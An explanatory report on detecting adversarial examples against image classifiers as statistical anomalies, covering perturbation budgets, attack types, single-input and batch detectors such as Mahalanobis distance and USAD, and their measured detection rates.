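# Detecting adversarial examples as anomalies, and what extra cameras and sensors add and cost

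## What is an adversarial example, and why treat it as an anomaly?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make an image classifier switch from the right label to a wrong one. The problem is older than modern image recognition. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004, and dates the first effective attacks on neural networks to 2013.

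Some defences try to make the model give the correct output despite the altered input. The defences described here try only to detect that something is wrong with the input and reject it, either because its statistics look unusual or because it doesn't match the data from other cameras and sensors.

### The perturbation budget

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses "natural" for an input that came about benignly. An image taken through fog or a dirty lens is still natural. If a classifier labels a natural input x correctly, an altered version x′ is an adversarial example when it is close to x but the classifier gives it a different label. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

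How close an adversarial example must stay to the original image is set by the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as truck and airplane. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), the most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 under the L∞ distance. This distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 means eight grey levels. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The attacker may change all 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in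 three colours) at once, raising some and lowering others. The other common measure, the L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Eight levels is about 3% of the brightness range, which is enough to make an undefended network mislabel images. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack with changes of up to eight levels, its accuracy fell to 0%.

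An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate the right change instead of guessing. For every pixel value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it pushes the output towards an error. The attacker then changes each value slightly in that direction, trims whatever exceeds the budget, and repeats. Projected gradient descent, one of the standard attacks in NIST's catalogue, works this way.

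### Three routes of attack

The simplest way to make an adversarial example is to edit the digital image. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) describes an attacker who can alter the picture pixel by pixel, and a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel fits that attacker well. This threat is realistic for a website that accepts uploads, but less so for a car, because the attacker would have to get between the camera and the computer.

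An attacker can also change an object in the scene, so that the camera captures the altered object. NIST gives two well-known demonstrations: black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign, and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. These attacks tend to use bolder patterns because they have to keep working as distance, angle and light change. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes that they are often conspicuous and less tightly constrained than digital attacks. A limit of eight grey levels has little relevance to a sticker, which can turn a white patch black while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

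The attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates two such attacks on cameras. One uses sound to disturb the image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The other uses an extra lens in front of the camera to enlarge or shrink part of the view. False signals can also make a laser sensor detect a vehicle that is not there. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge this feasible on certain hardware but still difficult on modern sensors for objects closer than 5 metres.

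Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Why reject an input instead of classifying it?

That phishing detector could mark a page as uncertain and pass it to a human analyst. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, always returns one of its labels, even when the input fits none of them well. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that abstain when a mistake is likely, an approach researchers were already studying in 1970. Abstaining is worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences.

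A classifier that can reject inputs has one extra label. It outputs its usual prediction if a rejection rule accepts the input, and "reject" otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the classes overlap and even a well-trained model would be guessing, from novelty rejection, for inputs where the model had little or no training data. Treating adversarial examples as anomalies mostly relies on novelty rejection, because it assumes that they fall where training data is scarce.

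Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that researchers had turned to detection because no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, has held up better than most defences. But in arguing for detection, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoDetect* that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy. A detector can often be added to an existing model, but someone still has to decide what happens to the inputs it rejects. This is harder for a car on a motorway, which immediately needs something else to go on, than for a mail service, which can hold a suspicious message for an hour.

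### The anomaly hypothesis

An altered image may be detectable as an anomaly even if a person cannot tell the difference. The main assumption, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), is that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural data. A distribution is the pattern of which inputs turn up and how often.

The geometry of image space makes this plausible. Every possible CIFAR-sized image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of these points are meaningless noise, and natural photographs occupy a thin sheet called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues measured that natural images of one class effectively occupy about 10 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class occupy about 3,060. Almost every direction therefore leads away from natural images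 into regions where the network still gives confident labels. An attack that follows the network's gradients will probably leave the sheet, and a detector that models the sheet well enough could catch it.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gave early support for treating adversarial examples as anomalies. Its statistical test could distinguish a batch of them from natural data, but statistical confidence fell as the batch shrank, and the test could not identify which inputs in a mixed set had been altered. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues more recently analyzed models that link images with text. They argue that, in such a model's internal representation, an attacked image is on average farther from randomly chosen clean images than its unaltered version is, though there may be many exceptions.

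Adversarial examples may not be unusual compared with natural data as a whole, because an attacker starts from a valid image and changes it as little as possible. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) proposes a narrower hypothesis, that the altered input is typical of its true class but unusual for the class the model predicts. For example, an altered dog picture that a classifier labels "cat" still resembles other dog pictures but is unusual among cat pictures.

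"Tampered with" and "out of distribution" are thus separate properties. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, sort anomalies into unintentional and intentional ones, and each property can occur without the other:

- **Out of distribution, nobody tampered.** CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fish.
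- **Tampered with, still in distribution.** Suppose someone has written a 4 with the top almost closed. An attacker darkens two pixels in the gap, and the classifier now reads a 9. A person still reads a 4, and lots of people write their 4s like that.

The second kind of attack lies on the manifold, near the border between two classes. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that no model can avoid these attacks entirely, since some natural inputs are ambiguous. Novelty rejection would not catch the altered 4, although ambiguity rejection might. The fish, by contrast, is not an attack, so flagging it usually counts as a false alarm, even though refusing to call a fish a cat was the right decision.

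### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, a single number that is higher the more unusual the input looks, and flag the input if its score exceeds a set threshold. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, choose the threshold on one part of their data and test it on another. The table gives invented scores for five natural inputs and four attacks, with the outcome at each of three thresholds.

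| Input | Anomaly score | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: clear street | 0.1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Natural: parked cars | 0.2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Natural: street at dusk | 0.3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Natural: fog | 0.5 | flag | pass | pass |
| Natural: dirty lens | 0.7 | flag | flag | pass |
| Attack A | 0.4 | flag | pass | pass |
| Attack B | 0.6 | flag | flag | pass |
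| Attack C | 0.8 | flag | flag | flag |
| Attack D | 0.9 | flag | flag | flag |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of natural inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector catches three attacks out of four and wrongly flags one natural input out of five, so the rates are 75% and 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every attack but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false alarms but misses half the attacks.

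Papers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random natural input. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a natural input, and the attack scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 85%. Random scoring would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

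A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless, because it has to run at a chosen threshold and may raise too many false alarms there. For example, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 18 false alarms a minute on a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

### What the attacker knows

All of these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker, including the unaware and the informed. The unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge") attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. The informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") knows the detector and its parameters, and looks for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

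An attacker between these two knows the detection method and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real system. This often works because they tend to transfer from one model to another.

A detector that fails against the unaware attacker will fail against the others too, but one that succeeds may still fail against informed attackers, who have defeated most published detectors. An attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier but doesn't know about the detector is still unaware. The standard security terms can obscure this. NIST classifies attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box according to whether the attacker has full, partial or minimal knowledge of the system, and it includes adaptive attacks in the white-box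 category.

### Sensors and how systems combine them

A detector can use more than a single picture. Automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor, and an attack on one may not affect the others.

A camera records colour and brightness on a flat grid, but not distance, so a small object nearby and a large one far off can cover the same pixels, as the standard camera model derived in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows. A stereo camera recovers distance by triangulation, using how far each point shifts between two views (*Physical AI*, 2026). LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Distance is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works well in darkness, rain and fog, but its picture is coarse.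 Cameras, LiDAR and radar are different modalities, or kinds of sensing, whereas a stereo camera is two sensors of the same kind.

Sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate of the scene. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, sort the methods by when the combining happens:

- **Early fusion** merges the raw data, for example by projecting radar points onto the camera image before any network processes it.
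- **Middle fusion** first turns each sensor's data into features, the intermediate numbers inside a network, and merges those. It is the most widely used kind.
- **Late fusion** lets each sensor's own pipeline reach a conclusion, such as a list of detected objects, and merges the conclusions.

Late fusion keeps each sensor's output separate, so a consistency check can raise an alarm when the camera pipeline detects a pedestrian but the LiDAR pipeline detects nothing on the road.

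## How does a detector decide that a single input is abnormal?

A detector given only one picture has no second sensor to check it against, so it has to compare the picture with earlier natural pictures. Most detectors do this with numbers that the classifier computes while classifying the picture, such as the features that each layer outputs. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%.

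Detectors differ in which of these numbers they use and in what data they learn from. Some need only natural data, but others also need examples of attacks, which makes them more like ordinary classifiers than anomaly detectors.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The cheapest detectors use the output itself. If z_c is the logit of class c, its softmax probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

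where the sum runs over all classes. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these values, and the detector flags an input if it falls below a threshold. A picture that the classifier labels "cat" with 45% probability gets flagged, and one with 99% passes. The method needs no training, only some natural data for choosing the threshold, and it adds almost nothing to the running time.

The weakness of softmax confidence as a test is that softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an input that resembles none of them can still score highly if it resembles one much more than the rest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that an abnormal input far from the boundary between classes can get a very confident label. An attacker can also keep changing the image after the label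 has flipped, until the wrong label has a high probability.

The energy score keeps some information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Higher energy means a more unusual input. Suppose two pictures have the logits (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0). The differences between the classes are the same, so both have a maximum softmax probability of 98.7%. But their energies are −10.01 and −5.01, so a threshold of −7 would flag only the second. The energy score takes as little computation as the maximum softmax probability, but it still depends entirely on logits that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

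A related approach changes what the classifier outputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) trained a network to predict several word embeddings of the label. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. Their detector flags an input if the sum of the output vectors' squared lengths is too small. The detector learns only from natural data, but the classifier needs special training.

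### Distance in feature space

The features of the last hidden layer, just before the logits, contain more information than the output. Pictures of one class tend to form a cluster there, so a detector can measure how far a new picture lies from the nearest cluster.

Lee and colleagues model each cluster as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud around a mean. Write f(x) for the features of input x. The defender runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class, which gives the class means μ_c. The defender then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how widely the features spread around their class mean in each direction, and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to class c is

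d²_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance, makes a deviation count for more in directions where natural inputs vary little.

In an example with two features and two classes, the class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the shared covariance is diag(1, 0.25). The first feature has a variance of 1, the second 0.25, and the two vary independently. The squared distance is then the sum over both features of the squared deviation divided by the variance.

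- **The point (0.5, 0.25)** is nearest to the first class. Its squared distance is 0.5²/1 + 0.25²/0.25 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- **The point (3, 1.5)** is nearest to the second class. Its squared distance is (3 − 4)²/1 + 1.5²/0.25 = 1 + 9 = 10.

With a threshold of 5.99, the detector flags only (3, 1.5). This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution. If the features were Gaussian, 5% of natural inputs would lie farther than this from the mean of their own class.

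Most of the distance of (3, 1.5) comes from the second feature, which hardly varies in natural data. The point (5.8, 0) is also about 1.8 units from the second class in a straight line, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 3.24, so the detector accepts it.

The example also shows why softmax can miss such inputs. Lee and colleagues start from the fact that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same kind of probabilities as a softmax classifier. If the two classes are equally common, the point (3, 1.5) belongs to the second class with a probability of 98.2%, because it is even farther from the first class (a squared distance of 18). A softmax detector would therefore pass it. At (2, 0), halfway between the classes, each class has a probability of 50%. A softmax detector would flag this point, but the Mahalanobis detector would pass it because the squared distance is only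 4. An attack that ends near the border between two classes, like the altered handwritten 4, could get past the Mahalanobis detector in the same way.

A real network has hundreds of features per layer, which complicates the calculation. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse because some features are combinations of others, so implementations use the pseudo-inverse instead. The detector needs only modest memory and computation, since it stores one mean per class and one matrix, and computes one distance per class.

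The detector that Lee and colleagues published extends this formula by also scoring the features of earlier layers, after averaging each feature over the whole picture to save computation. Before scoring, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the input look more normal, the opposite of an attack, because this widened the gap between natural and abnormal inputs. That step requires a gradient computation for each layer, which makes the detector considerably slower.

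These additions greatly improved detection in one experiment, where the detector had to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from unaltered photographs of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the plain formula caught 54.5% of the house numbers and the full version caught 96.4%. Either addition on its own raised the figure above 91%.

The full version combines the scores from all layers into one weighted score. The means and covariances come from natural data, but Lee and colleagues set each layer's weight with logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on both natural and attacked images. The choice of training attack affected the results. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a very small change that crosses a class boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUROC against DeepFool was 91.6% when it had trained on DeepFool, but 78.1% when it had trained only on the fast gradient sign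 method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step.

It is also unclear why the Mahalanobis distance works. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores the classes and fits a single Gaussian to all natural data. This version detected attacks about as well as the original. Much of the signal may therefore come from features that are unusual for any natural picture, rather than from the class mismatch that the anomaly hypothesis suggests, such as an altered dog picture being unusual among cats.

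#### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

A Gaussian cloud is a crude description of a class. Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues applied to adversarial examples in 2017, makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. It compares the input with stored training examples x_i of the class that the classifier predicts:

K(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

Each of the n examples contributes almost 1 if its features are close to those of x, and almost 0 if they are far away. The constant σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. A low total means that few examples are close to the input x, so the detector flags it.

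The density detector needs more storage and time than the Mahalanobis detector, which uses only the class means and a matrix. For CIFAR-10, the density detector keeps the features of 50,000 training images and compares each new input with the 5,000 in its predicted class. Feinman and colleagues also measured how much the network's answer varies when it runs many times with random parts switched off. They combined this measurement with the density using a logistic regression trained on attacks.

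Ma and colleagues introduced local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a way to detect adversarial examples in 2018. It measures how quickly the number of neighbours around an input grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside, and in a space of d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2 to the power of d. If an input has 10 neighbours within some distance and 40 within twice that distance, its surroundings are two-dimensional. If it has 320 instead of 40, they are five-dimensional.

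The usual estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of natural data:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹

Adversarial examples tend to have higher estimates. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the underlying assumption that adversarial regions have low probability and are densely scattered through the network's high-dimensional feature space. An input that lies off the thin sheet of natural images has many more directions around it. The detector computes the estimate at every layer and again combines the results with a logistic regression trained on attacks. Finding neighbours in a small batch takes less computation than comparing the input with a whole class, but the detector has to repeat the search for each layer.

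### Reconstructing or simplifying the input

Another approach is to process the input in a way that should leave a natural image nearly unchanged, and to measure how much changes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which natural data vary most. A detector can describe an input using only those directions, reconstruct it from that description, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. An input that deviates in some other direction reconstructs badly. Ordinary PCA can only find flat structures, though. If the natural data form a ring, it cannot recognise the empty centre as unusual. Kernel PCA first applies a transformation φ that can straighten out curved structures:

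e(x) = ‖φ(x) − V Vᵀ φ(x)‖²

Here the columns of V are the main directions after the transformation, with the data centred on zero. The method learns only from natural data, and a later part of the report describes its use on driving images. The computation it needs grows quickly with the amount of data. Fitting it exactly on 5,000 examples requires a table of 25 million similarities, and each new input requires 5,000 comparisons, although approximations can reduce this work.

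Feature squeezing simplifies the picture instead and checks whether the classifier's answer survives. One way is to store fewer brightness levels, and another is to smooth the image. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities and s_j(x) is the j-th simplified copy, the score is the largest total change in the probabilities:

S(x) = max_j ‖p(x) − p(s_j(x))‖₁

Suppose the classifier gives a picture 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", but gives the simplified copy 20% and 80%. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. If a natural picture's probabilities move only from 90% and 10% to 85% and 15%, its score is 0.1.

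This can work because rounding erases many small changes. With 8 brightness levels instead of 256, the available values are about 36 apart, so a pixel with the value 120 becomes 109. An attacker who can change a pixel by up to eight grey levels can move this one anywhere from 112 to 128. Every value in that range rounds to 109 except 128, which rounds to 146, so rounding occasionally enlarges a change. Each simplified copy requires one more run of the classifier, and setting the detector's threshold requires only natural data.

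Some methods of this kind do learn from attacks. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that erases some pixels and fills them in again. It then passes the classifier's confidence on the restored picture to a second classifier trained on both natural and attacked images.

### Training a class for attacks

A defender can also train the network to recognize attacks directly, without an anomaly score. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, by Grosse and colleagues, added an extra output to the classifier for this. A network that classifies handwritten digits would have eleven possible answers, the digits 0 to 9 and "outlier".

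The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on natural data.
2. Attack it, using the training data as starting points.
3. Train a new classifier with the extra class, on batches that contain two thirds natural inputs and one third attacks, all of them labelled "outlier".
4. Create fresh attacks against the new classifier from test data, and count how many it assigns to the outlier class.

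In 2017, the new classifier detected between 99.8% and 100% of FGSM attacks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. But the training attacks were strong, changing pixels by up to 27.5% of the brightness range, or about 70 grey levels, compared with the eight levels common for CIFAR-10. Against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only a small number of influential pixels, the classifier detected 83.8% of attempts, and the other 16.2% succeeded.

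The classifier put about 0.5% of natural digits in the outlier class, and its accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The extra output adds almost no computation at run time, so most of the added work is generating attacks and retraining the network.

The method did poorly on DREBIN, a collection of about 129,000 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious. Grosse and colleagues described each app with 955 yes-or-no features. FGSM fooled the network about 92% of the time before it was trained with the outlier class, and about as often afterwards. JSMA also still worked, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3. The training did stop a less efficient version of JSMA, which had needed 6.6 changes before and afterwards failed even with 90.

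Results on a third dataset, MicroRNA, which contains blood measurements from people with and without breast cancer, depended on the model. Under the strongest attack, a logistic regression with an outlier class made the wrong decision on 87.2% of the altered inputs, while a small neural network did so on only 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited capacity of logistic regression.

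One experiment trained digit classifiers on one attack and tested them on another. A classifier trained on JSMA detected 96.6% of FGSM attacks at the usual strength, but one trained on FGSM detected only 9.6% of JSMA attacks, and the rest succeeded. The classifier trained on FGSM had learned to recognise the traces of that attack rather than abnormal inputs in general.

### Which of these are anomaly detectors?

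Strictly defined, an anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags everything else, so it can be trained without examples of attacks. Only some of the methods above meet this definition.

| Method | Learns from | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Natural data only | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | Natural data only | One distance per class |
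| Mahalanobis distance, full version | Natural data, plus attacks for the layer weights | Distances and gradients at every layer |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | Natural data, plus attacks for combining the two scores | Comparison with every stored example of the class, and many runs of the network |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Natural data, plus attacks for the layer weights | Search for neighbours at every layer |
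| Kernel PCA | Natural data only | Comparison with stored examples |
| Feature squeezing | Natural data only | One run of the classifier per simplified copy |
| Added outlier class | Natural data and attacks | Almost none |

Aldahdooh and colleagues make the same division, calling the groups "unsupervised" and "supervised", and put kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis detector in the supervised group. All three can also be used without training on attacks if the defender uses a single layer or weights all layers equally. But most published results come from versions trained on attacks, so they tend to overstate how well the distance alone works.

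A detector that learns from attacks may also need retraining when a new attack appears, and Aldahdooh and colleagues warn against very complex detectors for this reason. Detectors that use only natural data avoid this problem, but they can't distinguish an attack from fog or a dirty lens if both look equally unusual.

### Testing a whole batch

The remaining family of detectors examines many inputs at once. A two-sample test checks whether a batch of new inputs could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of natural inputs. It can detect a pattern too faint to see in any single input.

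The usual measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 if two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. For natural inputs x and x′ and new inputs y and y′, it is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

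To find out whether 0.2 is large, the defender can use a permutation test. The test pools all the inputs, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the measure. Random splitting removes any real difference between the sets, so the recomputed values show how large the measure gets by chance. If the original value exceeds 95% of them, the test flags the batch. This limits false alarms to 5% of natural batches, whatever the data look like.

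Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test directly to the input data, without using the classifier. They set the threshold with 10,000 rounds of random resampling and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test flagged all 200 random batches. For most attacks, 50 altered inputs were enough. On MNIST, JSMA required 100 because it changes only about 20 pixels per image. An attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel went undetected even in batches of 500. Grouping the inputs by class before testing lowered the required number in several cases.

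Harmless edits also moved the data, sometimes further than an attack did. The MMD between natural training and test digits was 0.105. FGSM raised it to 0.281 at a low strength and 0.603 at a high one, while mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306 and removing some of their pixels raised it to 2.159. The test detects that the data have changed, and an attack is only one possible cause.

This test is an anomaly detector in the strict sense because it needs only natural data and the incoming batch. Grosse and colleagues used known attacks only to evaluate it, although Aldahdooh and colleagues list it as supervised.

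#### A recent version: USAD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) mainly detects shifts in the features' average position. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks often barely move the average but change how the features spread out. Its test, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), combines two measurements of spread from the classifier's last hidden layer.

Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features scatter in the reference set and in the new batch. With the kernel it uses, a set's variance is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of different inputs in the set. The statistic is the squared difference between the two variances.

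Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how stable each input's features are under slight noise. The defender makes 200 copies of an input, adds faint random noise to each, and records how the features vary across the copies. Attacked images often lie close to a class boundary, where slight noise has a larger effect. The test compares these patterns of variation between the two sets of inputs, using the same formula as MMD.

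USAD combines both statistics and accounts for how they vary together on natural data, much as the Mahalanobis distance does with features. A permutation test sets the threshold, and no part of the procedure is trained on attacks.

In tests on CIFAR-10 where every image in a batch was an attack, USAD flagged all batches of 10 images that projected gradient descent had altered by up to four grey levels. An earlier MMD test that also used the classifier's features flagged 29% of them. Fainter attacks were harder to detect, even with batches of 50. At one grey level, USAD flagged 66% of the batches altered by projected gradient descent and only 30% of those altered by AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

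Real traffic would usually also contain many natural inputs, which dilute the signal. The table shows the share of batches USAD flagged when only a small part of each batch was altered, by up to eight grey levels. The test also flags about 5% of natural batches, so values near 5% mean it detected almost nothing.

| Share of attacks in the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
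| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

According to Zhou and colleagues, the test needs roughly four times as much data when the share of attacks halves. Increasing only the batch size soon stops helping, because the size of the reference set matters too. With n reference inputs and m new ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). For the 100 reference images in this experiment, a batch of 50 gives an effective size of 33, and a batch of 1,000 gives only 91.

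Combining the two statistics did not always help either. In batches of 50 images, where one fifth were attacks that changed pixels by up to four grey levels, variance discrepancy alone flagged 78% and the combination flagged 35%. Variance discrepancy is also much faster, taking 0.016 seconds per CIFAR-10 batch, while USAD takes 0.132 seconds. On larger ImageNet images, USAD took 0.77 seconds.

The combination is more useful when the attacker knows about the test. Against attacks designed to evade the statistic in use, variance discrepancy flagged only 19% of batches of 10, while USAD flagged 82%, and nearly all batches of 20. A stronger evasion attack, which optimised each image for longer and kept the changes as small as possible, reduced USAD's detection rate to 45%, even with batches of 50. A recent detector for single images caught none of the images altered by this attack.

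The limit on false alarms holds only if the reference set represents the natural inputs that the system receives. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of unaltered pictures of the same ten classes. The two statistics flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of the batches of these pictures instead of 5%. When they raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, both statistics still caught more than 99% of the fully attacked batches. A defender who knows what ordinary changes to expect can therefore adjust the thresholds to allow for them.

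#### Why a batch test cannot name the altered input

A batch test can show that some inputs have probably been altered without identifying which ones. This happens when each altered input is within the normal range on its own and only the batch as a whole is improbable. Similarly, if a coin comes up heads 65 times in 100 tosses, someone has probably tampered with it. About 15 of the heads are surplus, but nobody can tell which 15 because all heads look the same.

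The formulas do not work for a single input either. Variance discrepancy depends on the similarity between different members of a set, and a set of one has no pairs to compare. One input is also weak evidence about the distribution it came from, since very odd pictures occasionally appear in natural data.

A defender can still look for the inputs most likely to be adversarial by splitting the USAD statistic into one contribution per input and ranking the inputs by contribution, as Zhou and colleagues show. But the 5% limit on false alarms applies to the batch as a whole, so the top-ranked input may well be an unusual natural image. Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to a flagged batch by, for example, slowing down the sender, running a detector for single inputs or passing the traffic to a person.

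Batch tests are harder to apply to a car's camera. At 30 frames a second, the camera fills a batch of 10 in a third of a second, but the permutation test assumes independent inputs, and consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. In a small trial on 65 videos, Zhou and colleagues compared 40-frame clips with clean clips of the same kind of action and detected 81.5% of the attacks without a false alarm. A car on an unfamiliar road would have no matching clean clip.

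## How well do these detectors separate attacks from natural inputs?

An attack is easiest to detect when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Even then, published AUROCs range from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, depending on the attack and on which values from the network the detector uses. Most tests compare attacked images only with an equal number of clean ones. In use, a detector would also have to handle images affected by fog or dirty lenses, and attacks would be rare.

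### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 "post-hoc" detectors, which work with an already trained classifier. All 16 come from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection that covers natural shifts but not attacks.

The classifiers labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The four attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, projected gradient descent (PGD) and masked PGD. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels on the CIFAR pictures and four on ImageNet. Masked PGD changes only a small square of the picture, but can change it by any amount. PGD and DeepFool fooled the classifiers in more than 99.8% of attempts, while FGSM fooled the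 CIFAR-10 classifier only 59% of the time.

The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance to each class minus the distance to the training data as a whole.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |
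| Energy | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% | 10.64% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 48.40% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 50.99% |

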